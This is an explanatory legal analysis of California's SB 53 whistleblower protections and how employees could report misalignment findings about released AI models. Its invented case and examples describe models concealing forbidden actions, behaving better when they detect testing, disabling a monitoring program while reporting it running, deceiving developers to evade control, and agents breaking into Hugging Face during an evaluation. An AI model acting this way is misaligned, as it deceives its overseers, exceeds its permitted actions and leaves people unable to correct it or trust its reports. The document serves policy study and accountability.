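# California SB 53's whistleblower protections as a source of evidence about AI models already in use

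## What SB 53 is and which developers it covers

SB 53 is a California law that requires the companies behind the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage those models' worst risks and forbids them from punishing certain employees for reporting such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to the state's Business and Professions Code and a chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code.

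One of the risks in question is misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. For example, a coding assistant might delete files against instructions and then report that it left them alone. Developers test for misalignment before release and describe the results in a safety document, often called a system card, but these tests can't cover everything. After release, customers connect the model to tools and data that testers didn't think of, the developer's staff keep reading logs and building new tests, and behavior too rare to appear in testing starts to appear daily. Some models also behave better when the prompt reveals that they are being tested. A misalignment finding, meaning evidence of such unintended aims or actions, can therefore easily come after the system card that should have included it. For example, an employee might discover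 in March that a model released in January hides forbidden actions, and customers reading the system card would not know this.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at such a law was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he called for rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

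According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53's implementation for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state trusts AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. The law also gives government bodies the power to check the companies' claims. On this account, SB 53 is largely a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy.

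Wiener took up the experts' report within weeks. In a press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced amendments that added disclosure duties for the largest companies to SB 53. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the group of workers the bill protects. Industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed the bill.

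### The two parts, and the older rule beneath them

The enacted text, which LegiScan publishes as *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), puts the transparency rules in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code. They require developers to publish certain safety documents, to report certain incidents to the state, and to refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter is sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. It bars developers from gagging or retaliating against certain employees who report, and it obliges the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. (The bill also planned a public computing cluster, which has no bearing on whistleblowers.)

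California had a general whistleblower rule long before SB 53. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, as published in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), bars employers in any industry from retaliating against an employee who discloses information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation, but is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The rule doesn't cover disclosures about conduct that the employee has no reason to think is illegal.

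That condition is poorly suited to AI. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, observes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that novel AI risks often break no clear law. In 2024, an employee who found that a released model deceived the people supervising it would have had to name a statute that the deception violated, and there may well have been none.

SB 53 creates new legal duties for developers, including a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation. LawAI regards this as the first legal protection for employees who correct a company's claims about its own safety framework, though it covers only reports to the authorities, not to the public. SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken the law, which section 1102.5 has never done.

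Section 1107.1 protects employees' reports on two grounds. The danger ground applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The violation ground applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the transparency rules. Employees outside the new chapter keep their rights under section 1102.5 to report violations, but the danger ground does not protect them.

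### What the terms mean

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controller. Deploying a model means making it available to outsiders to use, modify or copy, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

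"Catastrophic risk" is the term on which the danger ground depends, and the act sets it high. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
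- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A misalignment finding will usually have to fit the second or third kind on the list and involve a risk that could plausibly lead to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

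SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events. Three involve actual harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds) and death or injury follows; a catastrophic risk comes to pass; or developers lose control of a model and it causes death or injury. The fourth, which is the closest SB 53 comes to describing misalignment, requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

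The new chapter protects covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". FindLaw shows the same wording in force on January 1, 2026.

The Business and Professions Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, but the Labor Code refers to foundation models, with no computing threshold. Read literally, the Labor Code lets an employee of a frontier developer report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the publication duties do not cover that model. The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents is also slightly longer, because it includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage.

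A frontier AI framework is the set of published protocols that a large frontier developer says it uses to manage catastrophic risk, and the law requires the developer to follow it. A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model; this report may be part of a system card. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of large developers' risk assessments of their own internal use of models.

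### Which companies qualify in late 2026

The act does not create a register of large frontier developers, and companies seldom disclose how much computing they used in a training run. Outsiders have had to estimate which companies are covered, and they disagree. LawAI wrote that as of January 26, 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that only OpenAI was a large one. Brookings, in *What is California’s AI safety law*, estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But the same article describes the computing threshold as several orders of magnitude above any current model. These claims can hardly both be right, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.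 The companies Brookings named are best treated as likely candidates.

The companies' actions since then are better evidence. SB 53 requires a framework only from large frontier developers, so a company that publishes one under the act is in effect classifying itself as large. Anthropic published its framework on December 19, 2025, becoming the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic called the document its compliance framework for SB 53, so LawAI's count was probably already too low on the day it was published. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both frameworks cover the risk of loss of control, and Anthropic's also covers sabotage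 by AI. A company could publish such a document without being required to, but it would then be awkward for the company to argue in a retaliation case that the act did not apply.

For the other developers, the answer has to come from the two tests, revenue and computing power. Google, Meta and Microsoft each take in $500 million within days, so only computing power is in doubt. Google and Meta train flagship models to compete with OpenAI's, and those training runs probably used more than 10^26 operations. Microsoft is harder to classify because much of what it sells runs on OpenAI's models. For xAI, the doubt is about revenue. LawAI placed it above the computing threshold but did not count it as a large developer. The company is now called SpaceXAI, and the revenue test includes affiliates. If SpaceX controls it, or Musk controls both, SpaceX's billions in annual revenue put it above the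 revenue threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic can safely be treated as large frontier developers, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI very probably are too. These definitions may change, because the act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the design questions still open in November 2026.

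An incident at a covered company can still fall outside SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack and that Wiener called this a mistake.

### Challenges in the courts and in Congress

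SB 53 was still in force at the start of December 2026. According to the CBS News article *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Newsom has also signed two newer AI laws: SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors.

The lawsuit that could most damage SB 53 challenges a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025 to block that law, partly on the ground that compelled disclosure violates the First Amendment. On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* stresses that the ruling was limited, because the judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win but did not declare the law constitutional. The case went to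 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where California has asked the judges to affirm the ruling, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

The outcome depends largely on the standard of review. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive. *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published by Transformer, lists SB 53 among the statutes that a broad ruling could endanger. Such a ruling would affect the whistleblower chapter indirectly. SB 53 is severable, so if a court struck down the duty to publish, the rest could stand, including the protection for employees who report dangers. The protection for reporting violations would cover less, because developers would have fewer rules to violate.

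Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could have a similar effect. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. The order, the framework and the proposed statement are not statutes, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

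The federal bill closest to preempting state AI laws is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a three-year preemption in June (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026) and introduced the bill on July 23. Like SB 53, it applies above a threshold of 10^26 training operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53's transparency rules, but it is unclear whether duties already in force would count as new. Section 9(b) does not list protection from retaliation, and a savings clause would preserve generally applicable state law,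 which should include California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5.

Trahan has since changed direction, releasing an outline on November 19 that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January. On December 2, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as still legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

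## What developers must report, and which findings can go unreported

Under SB 53, a developer must disclose a finding about a model already in use only if the finding triggers one of five duties in sections 22757.12 and 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. The law imposes no general duty to announce that a released model behaves worse than its system card suggests.

### The five duties

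| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Applies continuously | The public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Before or at deployment |
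| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives OES in writing |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | OES, or another suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if imminent |
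| No materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers, with an extra rule for large ones | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Anyone | At all times |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Several bear on misalignment: how the company sets and tests thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments when deciding to deploy a model, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risks of its own internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 lets each company choose its approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer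 must comply with its own framework, so the framework can bind it to practices that the statute alone would not require.

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

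Developers also use their models for their own work, such as writing code and running experiments, often before outsiders get access. The internal-use summaries are meant to cover the risks of that use, and go only to the state.

An incident report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. LawAI expects the 24-hour rule to apply mostly when some harm has already happened and more is imminent, except in cases of deception, where increased risk is enough.

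No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own framework. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not protected.

The attorney general can seek civil penalties from large developers that break these rules, but must first learn of the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

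### An invented case

An alignment evaluator works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer, testing whether its models behave as the company intended. According to the system card for a model the company has released, the model hid forbidden actions in 0.2% of test runs. In these tests, the model receives a task and a list of forbidden actions, and the evaluator checks whether it takes one of them anyway and conceals it.

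This case and its numbers are invented. Forty days after the release, the evaluator reruns the published tests. The only change is to make it harder for the model to detect that it is being tested, perhaps by replacing placeholder names and toy files with realistic ones. The model now hides forbidden actions in 6% of runs, thirty times the published rate. The evaluator tells management, which decides not to publish the result.

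Management might reasonably have doubts, because more realistic tests can also be harder or more tempting, in which case the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. But customers use the model on real work, so the realistic version is probably the better guide for them.

### Where the finding can drop out

The company does not have to issue a new transparency report, because that duty arises when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and this model is the same on day 40 as it was at release. Each large developer also sets out in its own framework how much a model must change to need a new report, so a company that updates a model in small steps may never reach that threshold.

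This gives the company an odd incentive to leave the model alone, because it then doesn't have to publish anything. If it retrained the model to stop the concealment, the new version might count as substantially modified, and the company would have to publish a new summary of its risk assessments.

A new report might not mention the 6% anyway. SB 53 requires summaries but sets no minimum level of detail. The company can leave out the results of alignment tests if its framework does not treat those tests as part of its catastrophic risk assessments. It may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The enacted text of SB 53 requires the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so a customer could learn that a passage about test design is missing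 without learning the result of the test. The company must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which gives investigators an original to ask for.

The finding also isn't a critical safety incident. It involves no actual harm, and the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The evaluator's tests are designed to elicit deception, and making them more realistic doesn't change their purpose. The exclusion makes some sense, because without it a developer would have to notify the state whenever a good test worked, and would have a reason to build worse tests. But it also means a developer can collect strong evidence of misalignment in the laboratory without ever having to file an incident report.

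The evaluator could look for the same behavior outside the tests. If logs of the company's own coding agents showed the model hiding forbidden actions from the company's monitoring system, the exclusion would no longer apply. The event would still have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company could argue that a concealed file deletion does not. Logs of customers' use might help even less, because a model that deceives only a customer, and not the developer, falls outside the definition.

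SB 53 doesn't expressly require developers to search those logs. The 15 days run from the developer's discovery of the incident, and the act doesn't define discovery. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when it concludes that an event meets the definition, which might be weeks after an employee first reads the log. OES can also designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow those rules satisfies California's by complying with them, even if they don't require a report to the state.

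Of the company's reporting duties, the internal-use summary is the most likely to disclose the 6% figure outside the company. Developers generally use their own flagship models, and a model that conceals forbidden actions thirty times as often as the company believed is also more likely to circumvent oversight during internal use. If the company takes the new result into account in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, it must send OES a summary on its regular schedule. But the duty applies only to assessments the company has made. Unless its framework requires a new assessment, a company that doesn't do one has nothing new to summarize.

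Customers would not see the summary in any case. Internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. OES may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, it must also produce an anonymized, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but SB 53 provides for no similar report on the internal-use summaries. The state could therefore have the evaluator's result for years while customers kept relying on the 0.2% figure.

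LawAI also notes that SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger that meets the danger ground, but does not require the developer to report that danger to OES. The act therefore leaves it to individual employees to disclose such a danger before it becomes an incident.

### When silence becomes a misleading statement

The 0.2% figure matched the test results when the company published it, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would normally cover it. That would change if staff had already suspected that the model recognized the tests and the company had left this out of the system card.

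It is harder to say whether the figure becomes unlawful on day 40. SB 53 prohibits developers from *making* misleading statements but doesn't expressly require them to correct old ones. The attorney general could argue that a company that knows about the 6% makes the statement again each day it keeps the system card on its website, and that courts must construe the act liberally. The company would answer that the card describes tests run before release and that nobody could mistake it for a live measurement. The company's reading fits the wording better, so the evaluator probably can't count on the old system card alone as a violation.

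New statements carry more legal risk for the company. Suppose a salesperson tells a bank in the third month that the model conceals forbidden actions in only 0.2% of cases, or the company prints the old figure beside a successor model's score in its next system card. Management knew by then that the figure was wrong, so it could hardly claim good faith. To break the rule, the statement would still have to be material and concern catastrophic risk or its management. A test score alone might not qualify, but a claim that the score shows a low risk of losing control of the model probably would. Whether the company has broken this rule therefore depends mostly on what it has told people since day 40.

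### What companies have promised about released models

A company's framework could close several of these gaps. If a large developer promises in its framework to reassess a released model when new evidence appears, SB 53 makes that promise legally binding. But the promise has to be in that framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain more than one document where such a promise could appear.

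When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework under SB 53, it described a tiered system for evaluating capabilities and a process for responding to safety incidents, but mentioned no promise to reassess released models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it runs evaluations "at defined intervals" to detect warning signs of increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 makes this practice a duty only to the extent that the framework commits the company to it.

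Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary document that took effect on July 8, contains the more detailed promises. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Each report must include alignment evaluation results and describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. In the invented case, a company that followed this policy would have to address the 6% in its next Risk Report, though it could redact material for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety.

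The policy would not require Anthropic to publish sooner. Anthropic also promises analyses of individual models between Risk Reports, but only when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model or determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analyzed. More worrying evidence about a model that customers already use would not require one. Anthropic revised its approach to these extra analyses in May 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

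It is debatable whether a breach of the voluntary policy could violate SB 53. The act defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* fits that description. However, developers must comply with the framework they publish to meet the statute, and Anthropic has designated a different document for that purpose. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere. Anthropic's position is probably stronger. The ban on misleading statements still applies, because a developer that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy would be misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

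OpenAI has made a similar division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that OpenAI says go beyond current legal requirements, and the newer document applies only the relevant parts. An employee who finds a useful promise in the Preparedness Framework would have to check that it also appears in the Governance Framework.

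The focus on capabilities could be another obstacle. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes an approach to tracking capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and SB 53 likewise requires developers to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The evaluator in the invented case has found no new capability. The model could already hide forbidden actions at release, but it did so more often than the company had believed. A promise to reassess a model when its capabilities increase would not cover this finding.

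In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish and justify the changes within 30 days only if they also materially altered the Governance Framework.

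European rules may lead developers to make stronger promises, because OpenAI wrote its Governance Framework partly with the European Union's code of practice in mind, and Anthropic uses its compliance framework for regulatory requirements besides SB 53. According to Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), part of an AI safety nonprofit's comparison of developers, companies that sign the code agree to base decisions about a model's development, release and use on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. A company deciding whether to keep a model in use would find it hard to ignore a thirtyfold rise in concealment.

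METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted an example framework based mainly on the European code, with sections on monitoring models after release and on updating reports about them. If a company wrote such commitments into its California framework, the attorney general could enforce them. OpenAI's Governance Framework, however, is only the public summary of the company's European framework. A commitment that appears only in the full version would probably not bind OpenAI under SB 53.

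Google DeepMind used softer language in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company wrote, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help make frontier AI safer. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records the passage and notes that the institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at the company. SB 53 has since imposed its own incident rules, but DeepMind's commitment is hard to breach because it states only an aim, and it again depends on a capability threshold.

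In November 2025, Meta's framework was version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, and xAI's was a Risk Management Framework from that August. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026. It also finds that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. In the invented case, if the framework had no threshold to compare with the 6%, no outside auditor to check the comparison and no named person required to act on it, the company could keep a promise to reassess the model by holding one meeting and changing nothing.

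A company can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between February and July 2026. Because policies can change this often, an employee has to work from the version in force when the company failed to act, which may not be the one in force when it released the model.

A company can commit firmly to reassessing a model without committing to publish the result. It could repeat its risk assessment with the 6% included, conclude that the risk remained acceptable, and keep the analysis private, all while following its framework. But if management refused to do a reassessment that the framework required, the company would be violating SB 53, and the evaluator could report that violation without having to show that the model endangered anyone.

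## Deciding whether a misalignment finding qualifies for protection

SB 53 protects a report only if the covered employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information meets either the danger ground or the violation ground in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. The importance of the finding isn't enough by itself. An employee can rely on both grounds in a single report, so a weak argument about danger doesn't undermine a good one about a violation.

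### Reasonable cause to believe

Both grounds require reasonable cause, meaning that a reasonable person who knew what the employee knew could have believed that the danger was real or that the company broke the law. The employee does not have to prove either. A sincere belief is not enough on its own, although the anonymous internal process requires only good faith. LawAI calls reasonable cause a whistleblower-friendly standard and notes that it matches the one in California's older whistleblower law.

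In the invented case, the evaluator's belief would rest on test records. Management could dismiss a 6% rate of concealed actions much more easily if it came from 3 in 50 runs than from 300 in 5,000. Management's suspicion that the realistic tests are simply harder would not defeat the evaluator's claim, because reasonable people can disagree about what a result means. The report should still qualify if someone later found a bug in the test that the evaluator could not have known about, but the claim would be much weaker if the evaluator knew about the bug and reported the 6% anyway.

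### The danger ground, element by element

The danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The definition of that term, which FindLaw reproduces, includes three kinds of model conduct. The evaluator could rely on two of them, evading control and carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Evading control is the closest match, because a model that takes a forbidden action and hides it keeps the people in charge from correcting it. The company could reply that evading control means more drastic behavior, such as copying itself to an outside server or resisting shutdown. The act defines neither "evading" nor "control", but courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the act, includes the Legislature's finding that policymakers and the public need to be alerted to serious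 risks. The broader reading therefore has a fair chance. The definition also covers evading the control of a *user*, so hiding an action from a customer can count, even though deceiving only a customer is not a critical safety incident.

The argument from unsupervised crime is harder to make. The company could say that its staff were monitoring the model, and the evaluator would have to answer that monitoring isn't meaningful if the model hides what it does. The listed crimes, such as assault and theft, also depend partly on intent, and the act does not explain how to apply an intent requirement to a model. LawAI notes that attacks directed by a human fall outside the definition, however large. That limit shouldn't hurt the evaluator's case, because the model acts against its instructions.

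The possible harm must also include more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, or $1 billion in property damage. An accident that killed 49 people would very probably meet this threshold, because it would very probably also seriously injure at least two others. LawAI's objection that a risk of 49 deaths would be too small to report is therefore correct only if fewer than two other people would be seriously injured.

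All of this harm must come from a single incident. The evaluator's 6% is a frequency, so it doesn't show whether any one event would be severe enough to meet the threshold. If a model concealed forbidden actions in 6% of a million tasks, it would do so 60,000 times, but 60,000 small harms would not add up to a catastrophic one under the act. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times, which might not qualify either.

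The higher frequency still helps the evaluator show that a catastrophe is likely enough to matter. If one concealed action in ten million would lead to a catastrophe, a model that conceals its actions thirty times as often would be roughly thirty times as likely to cause one. The act requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no minimum probability, so a large increase in a small risk could be enough.

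The resulting danger must also be "specific and substantial", which the act does not define. "Specific" presumably rules out a general worry that deceptive models are dangerous. Suppose the company sells the model to electricity grid operators, who let it schedule maintenance but forbid it to disable protective equipment without approval. The evaluator could report that the model might disable the equipment, hide this from the operators and cause a blackout that kills or injures hospital patients. That report identifies the customers, the forbidden action and how people would get hurt. If the evaluator knows of no such use, the 6% is good evidence of misalignment but perhaps not of a specific danger.

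An employee can't always rely on the billion-dollar threshold for property loss, because the danger ground requires both a catastrophic risk and a danger to public health or safety. A model that might steal $2 billion from a bank could pose a catastrophic risk through property loss alone, but the company could argue that a purely financial loss endangers nobody's health or safety.

The exclusions matter less. The exclusion for publicly available information has no bearing on concealed actions. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software is excluded only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. In the grid example, the operator's software would switch off the equipment, but the model would have given the command.

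The exclusion for lawful federal activity is more controversial. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, compares it to the federal government's atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still damaged people's health. An article in the San Francisco Public Press warns that employees would have no protection if they raised concerns about a federal agency accidentally killing people with an out-of-control AI system. That may overstate the exclusion, since an employee could argue that the risk comes from the model's defect rather than the agency's activity. But an employee who can choose between examples would be safer using a civilian one.

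### Why a violation is often easier to show

For the violation ground, the employee needs to identify a duty that the transparency rules place on the company and have some facts suggesting that the company failed to perform it. The section doesn't require the violation to endanger anyone or reach a minimum level of seriousness. According to LawAI, the relevant violations include misleading statements, unreported critical safety incidents, breaches of the company's own framework, changes to that framework without a justification, and transparency reports that lack required information.

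Most of these leave documents and dates. An evaluator can compare a published promise with the company's records to see whether the company kept it. But evaluators seldom know enough about customers, infrastructure and emergency services to predict whether a concealed action could injure 51 people.

The violation must already have happened, because the statute covers a belief that the developer "has violated" the rules. If the company discovered a critical safety incident ten days ago and has 15 days to report it, an employee who complains that it has filed nothing is too early. (An employee who reasonably thinks that the deadline has passed may still qualify, even if the company proves to have had more time.)

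Some of the rules also depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework. To use the ban, the employee has to show that a statement concerned one of these subjects, but not that the risk was substantial. A false claim that a model poses no risk of escaping control could break the rule even if the actual risk were modest. It is unsettled whether a statement that was accurate when the company made it becomes misleading later.

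### Four variants of the invented case

Small differences in the facts can determine whether the evaluator's report qualifies. The table assumes the evaluator is a covered employee of a large frontier developer.

| Variant | Danger ground | Violation ground |
|---|---|---|
| A. The finding comes from a test designed to elicit concealment | Possible, if the evaluator can connect it to a specific catastrophic danger | No, unless the company has also broken another rule |
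| B. The model conceals forbidden actions during ordinary internal use, and the company files no incident report | Possible, with better evidence than a test provides but the same threshold for harm | Yes, if the evaluator reasonably believes that the concealment showed materially increased catastrophic risk and that the company missed the deadline |
| C. The framework promised a reassessment that never took place | Possible only if the finding itself shows the danger; the missed reassessment adds little | Yes, if the promise was firm and its conditions were met |
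| D. The finding predates release, and the company left it out of the transparency report | Possible only if the finding itself shows the danger; the omission adds little | Yes, if the report had to include the result or if leaving it out made a statement about catastrophic risk misleading |

The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception is part of the definition of a critical safety incident, a term the danger ground doesn't use. An evaluator who has only a test result can therefore rely on it to show a danger, even though the same result would not require an incident report. As described above, the difficulty is connecting concealment in a test to a particular catastrophe outside it.

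If the evaluator can't make that connection, this variant offers no other basis for protection, because the company has filed everything it had to file and kept every promise in its framework. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the act doesn't oblige developers to update a risk assessment when someone discovers a new risk. A company can therefore keep an alarming result to itself if the result reveals no broken rule and suggests no identifiable catastrophe, and the act would not protect an employee who disclosed it outside the company.

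**B. Concealment during internal use.** Suppose engineers use the model to maintain the company's software, and logs show that it disabled a monitoring program and then reported that the program was running. This deception happened outside any test, so the company would mainly dispute whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

The evaluator's task is somewhat easier here than under the danger ground, because an event can show that catastrophic risk has risen without showing that the danger is already specific and substantial. The incident definition also doesn't mention public health or safety, so an increased risk of a billion-dollar theft could be enough.

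An example from 2026 suggests how state officials might approach such a claim. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. That decision is an imperfect guide to whether a disabled monitoring program would qualify, even though disabling one might look minor next to a break-in at another company. The part of the definition that can be met without harm depends on whether the model deceived its own developer, not on how much trouble it caused elsewhere. An employee who reported the hack as an unreported incident before the state announced its view might also still have had reasonable cause, since the state's later disagreement would not by itself make the employee's belief unreasonable.

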